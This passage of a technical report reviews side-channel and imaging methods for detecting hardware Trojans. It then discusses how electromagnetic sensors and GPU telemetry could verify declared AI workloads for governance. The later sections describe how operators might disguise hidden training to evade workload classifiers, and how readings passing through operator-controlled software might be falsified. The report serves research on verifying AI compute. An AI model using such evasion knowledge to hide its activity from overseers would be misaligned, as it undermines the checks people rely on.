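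A chip's emissions also change over months or years as its transistors age. Vutukuru and colleagues cite a test in which researchers heated eight microcontrollers at 140 degrees Celsius for a week and found a measurable shift in the frequency of their emissions. In another, two weeks at 80 degrees, roughly equivalent to four years of use, slowed the test circuits on four FPGAs. A detector that still uses its first recording as the reference after several years may therefore flag a Trojan-free chip because it has aged. Replacing the reference regularly would avoid this, but if a Trojan became active before a replacement, the new reference would include its emissions.

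Engineers can also compare readings from different places on the same chip. Zhang and Tehranipoor, in *RON* (2011), spread a network of ring oscillators across the chip for this purpose. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverting gates, so its output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its frequency is

f = 1 / (2 × n × t)

where n is the number of gates and t is the delay of each. Gates slow down when their supply voltage drops, so each oscillator works as a small voltage sensor. On a chip with slow transistors all the oscillators run slowly, but the ratios between them change much less. A Trojan that draws current near one oscillator changes that oscillator's ratio to the others.

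Zhang and Tehranipoor still needed golden chips to learn which ratios were normal. Their network took up 10.8 percent of a very small circuit but only 0.9 percent of a larger one. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017) report in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* that a later test on a custom-made chip only partly confirmed Zhang and Tehranipoor's FPGA results. They suspect that a counter on that chip measured the frequencies too coarsely.

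Lecomte and colleagues developed the idea further, using a grid of 60 ring oscillators and 24 FPGA boards. They measured each chip at rest, with the power on and the clock running but no encryption. They added a register of 8 to 64 bits to imitate a Trojan. The 64-bit version lengthened the period of the nearest oscillator by 150 picoseconds even when the register was idle. Running the register added only about 9 picoseconds more. But the periods differed by more than 500 picoseconds between two Trojan-free chips, and by more than 200 within one chip, so no single reading could reveal the Trojan.

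The researchers reduced the variation in two steps. They first subtracted the overall average from the readings, which removes the difference between generally fast and generally slow chips. Then they averaged each sensor's reading over a whole production lot, so that random differences between chips largely cancelled. Finally they compared the new lot with a reference lot, one sensor at a time, using a standard statistical test:

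w = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the sensor's average readings in the two lots, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations among the chips in each lot, and n is the number of chips per lot. For the same Trojan, making the lots four times as large doubles w.

Statisticians often choose a threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms. Lecomte and colleagues call this rate "huge" for a manufacturer, who would throw away one sound lot in twenty. If a lot has to pass an independent test at each of 60 sensors, each with 5 percent false alarms, a sound lot will fail at least one test about 95 percent of the time. The researchers instead calculated the threshold from the values of w at the other sensors, assuming that a Trojan affects only a few of the 60.

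The researchers scored the method by the share of altered lots it flagged minus the share of sound lots it flagged. With the right setting, the score reached 100 percent for the 64-bit register, which took up 0.32 percent of the FPGA. When the threshold was too low, false alarms kept the score at or below 80 percent. For the 8-bit register, the score exceeded 80 percent but never reached 100. These results may be slightly too good, because the researchers had only 19 boards for this part and the larger lots had to share some boards.

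The team also tried an off-chip electromagnetic probe, which scored up to 98 percent for the 64-bit register but did not do well enough on the smaller ones. This supports putting sensors inside the chip, although the sensors here measured voltage rather than magnetic fields. Each oscillator had a short range, however, and often missed small registers a little farther away. Oscillators spread over a larger area detected more of them.

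This method is only partly self-referencing, since someone still has to check the reference lot by other means. It also depends on the Trojan being in every chip of a lot. Lecomte and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker would alter a single chip, while Ashok and colleagues think a factory might alter a small share of its chips. If only one chip in a lot of 15 had the 64-bit register, the effect on the lot's average would shrink from 150 picoseconds to 10, and the method would probably miss it.

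### Comparison with an expected regularity

Always-on Trojans have no inactive state to serve as a reference. Engineers would therefore like to find a property that all unaltered chips share, so that they could test a chip already in use without a golden chip or an earlier recording. Tahghigh and Salmani proposed such a test in January 2026, using an off-chip probe.

The detector records the same encryption many times, cuts each recording into windows and calculates a spectrum for each window. Longer windows separate neighbouring frequencies better but show less precisely when each occurred. For every frequency, the detector divides the average strength by the variance of that strength across the recordings. The result is high for signals that recur in the same way every time.

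The program then describes these results as a mixture of bell-shaped groups and chooses the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the description, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the data if the description is right. The program picks the description with the lowest BIC. Adding groups always improves the fit, which raises L, but it also raises k.

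The researchers then repeat the procedure with windows of other lengths. In a Trojan-free chip, different lengths should bring out different stages of the encryption, so the number of groups should change. An always-on Trojan adds a signal that is present at every length, so the number should change less.

The January experiment used 500 recordings of an AES circuit with and without a key-leaking Trojan. Without the Trojan, the program found many groups in short windows and fewer as the windows grew longer. With the Trojan, the number of groups was lower and steadier, at about three for medium-length windows. In March, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) added a second Trojan, an oscillator that ran independently of the encryption. It also measured how often the program reached its limit of ten groups and how much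 the number of groups varied between runs.

This time the key-leaking Trojan kept the number of groups near the limit of ten at every window length, whereas the same type of Trojan had given about three in January. The number was steady in both experiments, as the theory predicts, but it was unusually low in January and unusually high this time. With the oscillator Trojan, the number instead fell as the windows grew longer, much as it had for the Trojan-free circuit in January. The researchers could explain each pattern afterwards because they knew which Trojan was present. An engineer testing one unknown chip would not yet have a fixed rule for telling whether it contained a Trojan.

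Neither paper reports a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a test across several chips. The method should be less sensitive to manufacturing variation than a direct comparison because it ignores the signal's absolute strength, but nobody has measured this. Tahghigh and Salmani acknowledge that probe position and surrounding noise can still affect the result. The overall pattern stayed the same when they varied the limit on the number of groups between 8 and 12.

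Anyone using a reference-free method must trust the regularity it relies on. Tahghigh and Salmani found theirs by studying a circuit they knew to be Trojan-free, so they did use a reference to develop the rule. Another design might behave differently even without a Trojan. For instance, a chip with a steady oscillator of its own might look altered.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if Trojans are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 chip in 10,000 contains a Trojan. The detector catches 95 percent of the altered chips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones, the same error rates that Ngo and colleagues calculated for their largest Trojan. A buyer tests one million chips:

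| | Chips | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Sound | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

The detector raises 50,090 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 0.2 percent. The general formula is

share of real alarms = d × p / (d × p + a × (1 − p))

where p is the share of altered chips, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since 100 real alarms among 50,095 are still only 0.2 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

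A false-alarm rate this low is hard even to measure. If a detector tested eight Trojan-free chips without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,500, engineers would have to test more than 30,000 Trojan-free chips without a false alarm. None of the experiments described here tested nearly that many.

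Repeating the same test on the flagged chips removes false alarms caused by random noise, but not those caused by manufacturing variation, which stays the same from test to test. A second test of a different kind is more useful. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 90 altered chips and 2,500 sound ones would fail both, and the share of alarms that were real would rise to 3.5 percent. The first test is still useful as a filter, because only about 1 in 190,000 of the chips it passes is altered, compared with 1 in 10,000 before testing.

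### Dormant, small and quiet changes

Side-channel detectors work best on large, active Trojans. A dormant Trojan has less activity to measure. Vutukuru and colleagues cite a neural network that, in a test on two FPGAs, recognised all the always-on Trojans but only 92 percent of those with a trigger. They also describe a method that relies less on the Trojan's own emissions. Researchers send a radio-frequency signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which changes with the circuit's structure and switching. This method detected every Trojan in the researchers' tests.

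Timing can also reveal a dormant Trojan. In a separate experiment on one FPGA, Ngo and colleagues shortened the clock period in steps of 35 picoseconds until the encryption circuit made errors, which showed how long each signal took to arrive. Two dormant Trojans changed some of these delays by up to a nanosecond. A Trojan could affect signals it had no logical connection to, because it shared a power grid with them. The experiment did not include variation between chips.

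Very small Trojans are hard to detect with any method that measures current, because a Trojan's effect shrinks with its size while manufacturing variation stays the same. A Trojan that takes up a small percentage of a chip can still contain many logic cells. On a chip with ten million cells, a 0.5 percent Trojan would contain 50,000, and Ngo and colleagues calculated a 26 percent miss rate for a Trojan of that relative size.

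Some malicious changes draw almost no extra current. Lecomte and colleagues say that their imitation Trojan represents only Trojans made of added logic gates. Ashok and colleagues exclude analog Trojans and changes that neither add nor remove logic. The detection rates in these studies therefore do not apply to such changes, and engineers may have to examine the chip's physical structure to find them.

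### Magnetic images

A quantum diamond microscope images the magnetic field above a chip. Ashok and colleagues opened the package of an FPGA and laid a diamond about 4 millimetres square on the silicon. A thin layer of the diamond contains many defects, each a nitrogen atom next to an empty place in the crystal. The defects glow red under green laser light and dim when microwaves are applied at certain frequencies, which depend on the magnetic field. A camera records the glow across the diamond, and a computer turns it into a map of 600 by 600 points, each about 6 micrometres wide.

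Each measurement takes one to five minutes, so the map shows the average field. This includes the field of steady currents, which a coil cannot detect, but not the rapid changes that a coil detects best. The two kinds of sensor could therefore complement each other.

The researchers measured each circuit 80 times. A neural network reduced each map to a few numbers, and a second program grouped the maps by similarity, without labels showing which came from altered circuits. A buyer could use the same procedure on a batch of chips, then take apart one chip from each group and compare it with the design. The buyer needs no golden chip at the start but has to trust that all the chips in a group are the same.

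On Trojans from the Trust-Hub library, the method classified 87 percent of the maps correctly on average, with 3 percent false positives and 2 percent false negatives. Most of the remaining maps did not fit any group. These are percentages of maps, not chips, and Ashok and colleagues left the effect of variation between chips to a later study. The averages exclude the Trojan with the smallest trigger, which took up 0.5 percent of the logic, because that trigger lay outside the area under the diamond. For that Trojan, the method missed 27 percent of the maps and wrongly flagged 13 percent.

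The researchers considered the Trojans in the library too large for a demanding test, so they also built a series of simpler ones in different sizes. The method found most of the larger ones. For the seven that were smaller or switched more slowly, it missed between 64 and 100 percent of the maps. Small Trojans therefore remain hard to detect even with a sharper picture of the current.

### Electron-microscope images

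An electron microscope shows the structure of the circuit, so the chip does not have to be running. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues used one on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back, took thousands of pictures of the layer containing the logic cells, and had a program compare every cell with the design files.

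According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. Each chip had ten changes, some adding cells and others replacing them. There were 40 changes in total among 3.4 million cells.

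| Manufacturing process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes, each a single cell. Of the side-channel experiments above, only the one with labelled recordings recognised changes about that small across several chips, and its program had been given examples of them beforehand. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which has the smallest cells. Puschner and colleagues found replaced cells harder to recognise than added ones, and expect better microscopes and software to help. Such improvements may only help up to a point, because some cells with different functions look the same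 in these pictures.

Only 37 of the program's 554 alarms, about 7 percent, were real, because altered cells were rare. But false alarms take less work to check here than in a side-channel test. An engineer can look at the picture of each flagged cell, and many of the false alarms came from visible dust or debris. When a side-channel detector wrongly flags a chip, the engineer may have nothing to look at without taking the chip apart.

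The method requires trust in the design files. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and that the threat comes from manufacturing or transport. If a dishonest designer put a Trojan in the layout, the pictures would match the files and the method would miss it.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If a share q of the chips is altered, the probability that a random sample of k chips includes at least one of them is

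1 − (1 − q)^k

If the factory altered every chip, the buyer only has to destroy one to examine an altered chip. If it altered 1 in 10, the buyer has to destroy 29 for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. If it altered 1 in 10,000, as in the example above, the buyer has to destroy about 30,000 for the same chance.

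## What changes when the chip is an AI accelerator

Wang and colleagues' sensor array covered 28,806 logic cells running at 33 megahertz. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at up to almost 2 gigahertz and draws up to 700 watts. A coil works the same way on both chips, but an altered circuit would be a far smaller share of the circuitry on the H100, and an array dense enough to find it would produce an enormous amount of data. Checking whether a chip is doing its declared work is an easier sensing problem, because the relevant activity involves most of the chip. Several groups have recorded that activity with sensors placed outside the GPU.

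### How much larger the chip is

The test chip's array has 36 wires in each direction, 16 micrometres apart, so the whole chip is about 0.56 millimetres wide. About 2,600 such chips would fit on an H100. Newer accelerators are larger still. Nvidia's Rubin GPU joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print.

| | Test chip | H100 | Rubin |
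|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 28,806 cells | 80 billion transistors | 336 billion transistors |
| Silicon | one die, about 0.3 mm² | one die, 814 mm² | two dies, each near the maximum size |
| 1.14 percent of the circuit | 329 cells | 0.9 billion transistors | 3.8 billion transistors |

The last row scales up T3, the smallest Trojan on the test chip. On an H100 the same share would be about 0.9 billion transistors, far more than an attacker would need.

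Governance circuits would be much smaller than that. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each accelerator. Each block would stop essential operations if it found no up-to-date authorisation. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, or one two-millionth of the number in an H100. Even 10,000 blocks would have less than half as many transistors as the scaled-up T3, and a malicious change to one block might involve only a few gates.

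In absolute terms, however, T3 was probably smaller than one of these security blocks. Its 329 cells contain a few thousand transistors, since a simple logic gate has four and a one-bit memory cell has twenty or more. The array detected T3, but on a tiny chip that was repeating a single task.

### Why the share of the whole chip is only a rough guide

A small coil responds mainly to the current beneath it, so the rest of the chip affects its signal much less than the chip's size would suggest. An H100 has on average about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. A square coil 100 micrometres wide, somewhat smaller than those on the test chip, would cover about a million of them. One security block would make up about 4 percent of that million, roughly 80,000 times its share of the whole chip.

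Even the local share is a share of transistors rather than current. In an invented example, an altered block draws an extra 0.4 milliamperes. That is a fifth of the background variation among arithmetic units whose current varies by 2 milliamperes from moment to moment, but eight times the background variation in a quiet area where the current varies by 0.05 milliamperes. A large Trojan in a busy area could therefore be harder to find than a small one in a quiet area.

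The background on a GPU also changes more than it did on the test chip, which repeated one task at a fixed clock speed. A GPU serving customers handles varied requests and adjusts its own clock speed, so an engineer would have to distinguish a Trojan from an ordinary change of task.

These difficulties mostly concern Trojans. A verifier who wants to know whether a GPU is training a model is looking for a pattern in activity that draws hundreds of watts, and even a cheap sensor outside the chip can detect it. Interpreting the pattern is harder. An on-chip array might help by showing, for example, whether the arithmetic units or the memory connections are busier.

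### What an array would cost

On the test chip, the array's switches took up 5 percent of the area. The same grid on an H100 would need about 3.2 million switches and 41 square millimetres. That area could hold some 4 billion ordinary transistors, ten times as many as in 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks. The switches could take up less area than this, since a newer manufacturing process allows smaller transistors and coils of fixed shape would need fewer switches.

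The wiring may be a bigger obstacle. The array took 6.25 percent of the routing capacity in the top metal layers, which on a GPU distribute most of the supply current. A GPU that draws 700 watts at about 1 volt needs roughly 700 amperes. If all the space for the coils came from the power grid, the resistance of those layers and the power they lose as heat would both rise by about 7 percent. Petrie notes that chip designers routinely add ready-made blocks from other firms, so adding security blocks would be standard procedure. An array of coils would be harder to add this way because it spreads over the whole chip and takes space from the power grid.

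The coils would also produce a lot of data. Wang and colleagues recorded frequencies up to 120 megahertz, about 3.6 times their chip's clock. For a 1.7-gigahertz clock, the same multiple is 6.2 gigahertz. A converter must take at least two samples per cycle at that frequency, or about 12 billion samples a second per coil. Covering an H100 would take about 81,000 coils of the size above. At one byte per sample, they would produce a petabyte every second, around 300 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Designers would have to read only a few coils at a time or process the signals next to each coil. The test chip's 16 sensors already shared four output channels.

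A verifier of compute use may not need such fast sampling. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the pattern of AI work in a GPU's supply current lies mostly below about 20 kilohertz. But a coil gives a very weak signal at these frequencies. If the current under a six-turn coil 100 micrometres wide swung over a range of 9 milliamperes (roughly that area's share of 700 amperes) 20,000 times a second, the coil would produce only about 0.2 microvolts. The burst in the earlier example, 1 milliampere in one nanosecond, gave 0.3 millivolts. Hall plates or magnetic tunnel junctions would suit such slow changes better. The tunnel-junction array that Jacob and Jaiswal patented would lie as a mesh over the chip and could map temperature as well as current.

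### Packaging and cooling

An accelerator's packaging is one argument for putting the sensors inside the chip. An H100 die lies face down on a layer of silicon that connects it to stacks of memory chips, and a cooler presses on its back, leaving no room for a probe directly above the die while the GPU is running normally. Rubin is even harder to reach. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* describes a fully liquid-cooled tray and eight memory sites around the GPU's two dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives an expected power draw of more than 1,000 watts for the GPU, although Nvidia has not published a figure.

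Coils in the metal layers would fit under any cooler, but they would cover only the die that contains them. Rubin would need an array in each of its two compute dies, and neither array would cover the memory stacks, which are separate chips.

Coils also have to be designed into the chip before manufacture, so they can't be added to accelerators already in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this problem for on-chip verification in general. Making one function more secure may mean delaying or changing the whole chip, which companies have commercial reasons to resist. Replacing 4 million H100s at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. The paper therefore also considers separate hardware designed only for verification.

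### What accelerators already measure

Accelerators already contain many sensors and counters, because their makers need them to control power and find faults. According to Ansari, the H100's counters record floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on the links to other GPUs and to the host computer. The operator's software can read some of the sensors and counters, including those for power, temperature and clock speed, and the readings update tens of times a second.

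If a rule limits the number of operations, an operation counter suits it better than a magnetic sensor, which cannot count operations directly. Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest form of on-chip metering but the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them. Gargiulo and Kulp likewise warn that a reading may be false if it reaches the verifier through software the operator controls. Building a coil into the chip would not solve this problem, because its readings also have to leave the chip.

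*ShadowScope* (2025) proposes moving the check onto the GPU. Each of the GPU's multiprocessors, the repeated units that do most of its arithmetic, would record hardware events while running a program and send the records over the GPU's internal network to a new validator circuit. If the records did not match expectations, the circuit could trigger a halt to the program and an alert to the host computer. An on-chip array for checking declared work would require a similar design, but with magnetic sensors instead of event counters.

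GPUs may already have processors that could handle such readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small control processors on the die. The paper describes them as promising for governance functions because they have direct access to the chip's state and are harder to tamper with than a separate part. Coils would still need their own amplifiers and converters, which are analog circuits that a software update cannot add.

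### What sensors outside the chip pick up

Four studies have measured magnetic or electromagnetic emissions from GPUs running real programs. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a three-dollar magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable to identify the neural network it was running. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same type of sensor on the outside of a computer case to detect intruders secretly mining cryptocurrency on the GPU. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, for a 2026 security conference) identified networks from radio emissions picked up several metres away. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of a model's parameters, or weights, both next to the silicon and at a distance.

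| Study | Chips | Sensor position | What the researchers inferred | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V and other Nvidia cards | Millimetres from the power cable | Types, order and sizes of a network's layers | 96.8% of signal samples matched to the right operation (Titan V) |
| Xiao, Li and colleagues | 14 Nvidia and AMD cards | Outside the case, up to 24–28 cm away | Whether the GPU was mining | 98.6% of mining recordings detected, at most 0.7% false alarms |
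| Xiao, Feng and colleagues | Five Nvidia RTX cards | Up to 6 m away | Types, order and sizes of a network's layers | 97.6% accuracy for layers, 94.0% for their settings |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Directly over the die | Weights of a small network | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, longer range | RTX 4090 | 25 and 100 cm away | Words generated, traces of single weights | Each generated token visible; weight recovery not practical |

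A network's layers are visible in the magnetic signal because the GPU runs one operation at a time. It divides each operation among its cores and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next. During the wait the cores draw less current, so the signal drops sharply. The strength and duration of the signal between two drops depend on the type and size of the operation. Maia and colleagues could separate most operations by taking about 47,000 samples a second. They found that the values of the data did not affect the signal. The signal was too weak unless the GPU processed enough data at once to keep its cores busy.

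During mining, a GPU assigns new groups of calculations to its multiprocessors at regular intervals, which produced a peak near 1.5 kilohertz on a GTX 1080 Ti. The frequency differs between GPUs, but MagTracer predicted it from a card's specifications and the mining method with an average error of 4.5 percent. Using this prediction reduced the average false-alarm rate from 2.4 to 0.3 percent. Training may lack a similar signature, because AI work is more varied than mining, which repeats the same short calculation.

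The magnetic field of the power cable is too weak to use from metres away, so the third team used radio emissions from parts such as the memory clock. These parts emit constantly, and the strength of their signal rises and falls with the GPU's memory traffic, much as an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries. The slow pattern of the layers therefore appears as changes in the strength of a high-frequency signal. The sidebands that Wang and colleagues found on the encryption chip arose in a similar way.

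### What the accuracy figures mean

Maia and colleagues' program labelled 96.8 percent of individual samples correctly. About three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, the most computationally demanding operation in image-recognition networks, so a program that always answered "convolution" would have been right about 75 percent of the time. The method was much weaker on short, rare operations. When it reported average pooling, a step that shrinks an image, it was right only 37 percent of the time. It reconstructed the order of steps perfectly for 40 of 64 test networks.

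The tests of MagTracer included 80 non-mining tasks, 36 of which kept the GPU more than 99 percent busy, so the detector could not identify mining by heavy load alone. It also worked in a room with more than 30 servers, where it detected 97.4 percent of mining recordings with no false alarms. But at its average false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, a detector that decides once a second would raise about 270 false alarms a day on every GPU. These would probably come in clusters, since a program that resembles mining in one second is likely to resemble it in the next.

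None of the four studies tried to separate training from inference. MagTracer counted AI training as a harmless task, and the other three teams recorded only inference. Their results show that the emissions contain detailed information about AI work, but a verifier would need to answer different questions, such as whether a chip is training a model or running inference. Researchers have since studied that question using measurements of a GPU's supply current.

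MagTracer's user owns the GPU and wants to catch an intruder who can attack only through software, whereas a verifier would be monitoring the owner.

### Results on another GPU

A verifier would want to use one set of reference recordings for thousands of accelerators. Two cards of the same model seem similar enough for this. Maia and colleagues trained their program on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, where it was still correct about 94.5 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but both cards ran the same software versions.

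Differences between card models are more of a problem. When Maia and colleagues tested a card that was missing from the training data, accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 percent and was highest when the data included a similar card. A MagTracer detector trained only on the GTX 1080 Ti detected an average of 83 percent of mining recordings on the other 13 cards, but only 49 percent on an RTX 3070. Xiao, Feng and colleagues identified layers with 85 to 92 percent accuracy on other cards of the same generation and about 70 percent across generations.

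Changing the software can also reduce accuracy. The third team trained its program on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, both common software libraries for AI. Accuracy for layers fell to 67 percent, but it was at least 95 percent when the training included examples from both libraries. The losses are therefore avoidable, but someone would have to keep making new reference recordings as GPUs and software change. That burden is similar to obtaining a golden chip, except that the reference is a known workload.

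All the cards in these tests were consumer or workstation models, apart from the Jetson, a small computer module. Large models in data centres usually run on many GPUs at once, each doing part of the work. Maia and colleagues easily distinguished cards in one computer if the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Xiao, Feng and colleagues expect that radio measurements would need several antennas to tell the GPUs apart, and left this to later work.

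### Signals close to the silicon

Horvath and colleagues' close-range experiment comes nearest to what an on-chip coil would measure. The Jetson's die has no metal cover, so they could place a fine probe directly over one of its multiprocessors. They recovered all the weights in the first layer of a small network, usually from a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer. Every active multiprocessor leaked some of the weights, though not necessarily all, and the probe's position mattered most. This supports the idea that sensors at different places on a GPU would pick up different parts of its work. It also means an array of sensors could reveal an operator's secrets to whoever reads it.

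The antenna near the RTX 4090 picked up far less detail. The GPU was running a language model with about a billion weights, and the number of tokens it generated was still clearly visible in the signal, because each token requires another pass through the model. Larger batches, in which the GPU answers several requests at once, made each pass take longer, though not in proportion to the batch size. An inspector who knew the batch size could compare the token count with a declared amount of inference.

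The weights were harder to recover. Horvath and colleagues tried to identify a single weight in each of three parts of the model from 100 centimetres away, through glass, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. Even with 2 million recordings, the true value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers say this is not yet a practical attack.

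In the same experiment, monitoring software reported that the GPU's clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz with larger batches, but the antenna still picked up the signal at 2,565 megahertz and almost nothing at the higher frequency. The researchers suspect that the clock was jumping between the two. An array on a GPU would also have to handle a changing clock.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an on-chip electromagnetic sensor array in an AI accelerator for checking how an operator uses the chip. *ShadowScope* would put a checking circuit on the GPU, but it uses event counters. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a data-centre GPU with a probe on its supply cables, as did *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 review by Islam, Tabassum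 and colleagues, covers side-channel tests of finished chips but mentions no on-chip magnetic array. It also found that the field has no standard platform for testing accelerator security.

Access to the hardware may explain part of the gap. Any researcher can buy a GPU and put a sensor next to its power cable, but only the company that designs an accelerator can put coils in its metal layers.

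## Checking declared workloads from the current a GPU draws

*EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) used a processor's emissions to check what it was running before anyone tried this on a data-centre GPU. It tested the small processors found in devices such as sensors and factory controllers. In 2026, four studies looked for AI training in the power or current that GPUs draw. Their detectors usually recognised training, and one also flagged other undeclared work. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because the researchers recorded few hours of ordinary work.

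### Checking a program by its signal

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues wanted to confirm that a device was still running its original program, even if an attacker controlled it. In the usual procedure, called attestation, the verifier sends the device a random challenge, and the device replies with a checksum, a number calculated from the challenge and the contents of its program memory. The verifier does the same calculation on a clean copy and compares the results. But malicious software might return the right checksum while staying on the device, so the verifier also needs evidence that the device did the calculation as prescribed. Earlier methods timed the reply, but timing can miss a small amount of extra work.

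The researchers recorded the processor's emissions instead, with a magnetic probe about 10 centimetres above an Arduino Uno (a hobbyist circuit board) and a 30-dollar radio receiver. The checksum program repeats a short calculation, which adds sidebands to the clock signal like those on the encryption chip with Trojans. The distance from the clock frequency to the nearest sidebands equals the number of repetitions per second. The Arduino's clock runs at 16 megahertz and each repetition takes 20 clock cycles, so this distance is 800 kilohertz. One extra instruction lengthens the repetition to 21 cycles and reduces the distance to about 762 kilohertz, a change that the cheap receiver could easily measure.

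In a test of one kind of tampering, the researchers correctly labelled all 10 altered runs and all 10 clean runs, using a single clean run as the reference, but 10 clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. They could also detect one added instruction on four other boards, including one with a 1-gigahertz processor running Linux.

In a longer test, the team checked a clean Arduino once an hour for 24 hours. False alarms became much more common after the second hour because the board's clock had drifted. The team eliminated them by measuring each sideband's distance from the clock line as a fraction of the clock frequency, because that fraction stays the same when the clock slows down. One receiver could check eight boards in turn, at about 10 dollars per board, but with 16 boards there was too much noise.

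The method is so sensitive because the verifier chooses a program whose timing hardly varies. The work of a GPU that serves customers has no such regular timing. But the experiment showed that a verifier needs only a recording of the correct program to detect tampering, without any examples of malicious software.

### Classifiers and signature checks

A verifier can interpret a GPU's signal in two ways, one of which is to use a classifier. This is a program fitted to labelled examples of training and of other work, and it assigns each new recording to the category it most resembles. The verifier can record the examples on its own chips, but the classifier then has to work on the operator's chips too, and on kinds of training that the verifier did not think to include.

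A signature check is fitted only to recordings of the declared work and flags any signal unlike them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed such a check for data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator would run its most common permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirmed what was running and recorded measurements such as power draw and network activity. The inspector would then use the recordings to monitor the same data centre. A mismatch would lead to a review of the code to determine whether the operator had broken the rules or the recordings needed updating.

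| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed beforehand | Training and other work, with labels | The declared work only |
| Meaning of a flag | The signal resembles training | The signal does not resemble the declared work |
| Main source of error | Chips or workloads unlike the examples | Declared work missing from the recordings |

Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced state could probably mislead a classifier based on power and similar measurements if inspectors had only limited access. They expect labelled recordings from the monitored data centre to make the classifier harder to mislead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a hybrid, in which the verifier records the permitted work on its own hardware. The verifier then needs less access to the operator's machines, but must show that recordings from one chip are valid for another.

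### A classifier that reads the GPU's own counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the classifier approach on the most varied hardware, nine types of GPU ranging from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres. They sampled nine of the GPUs' built-in readings, such as power and memory use, once a second. Their 1,404 recordings covered about 117 GPU-hours.

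Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 166 features of each 30-second window, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. Across all the recordings, it was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a GPU was training a model. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other windows as training.

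Energy is one of the more useful clues to whether a GPU is training or running inference, because training takes about three times as many operations per token and so uses roughly three times as much energy on the same text. But a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed cannot tell from the energy alone whether it trained on a short text or ran inference on a long one.

The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is not reliable by itself either. In 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tested, this balance was within the range typical of training. The classifier must therefore also use the pattern over time.

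When the researchers left one GPU type out of the training data and tested on it, the classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time. Training on only one GPU type worked much less well. Classifiers trained on one consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs.

Disguised training was harder to recognise. The researchers developed 20 families of disguise and tested each against a classifier trained only on the others. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent, but it was only 43 and 87 percent for the two families designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. It was at least 99.6 percent for the four families that used several GPUs at once. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised that disguise every time. A verifier's success would therefore depend partly on how well it anticipated the operator's methods.

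The readings also have to be genuine. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's measurements at the wall. During ordinary workloads, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, so the GPU's readings were accurate when nobody interfered with them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the operator cannot alter the readings.

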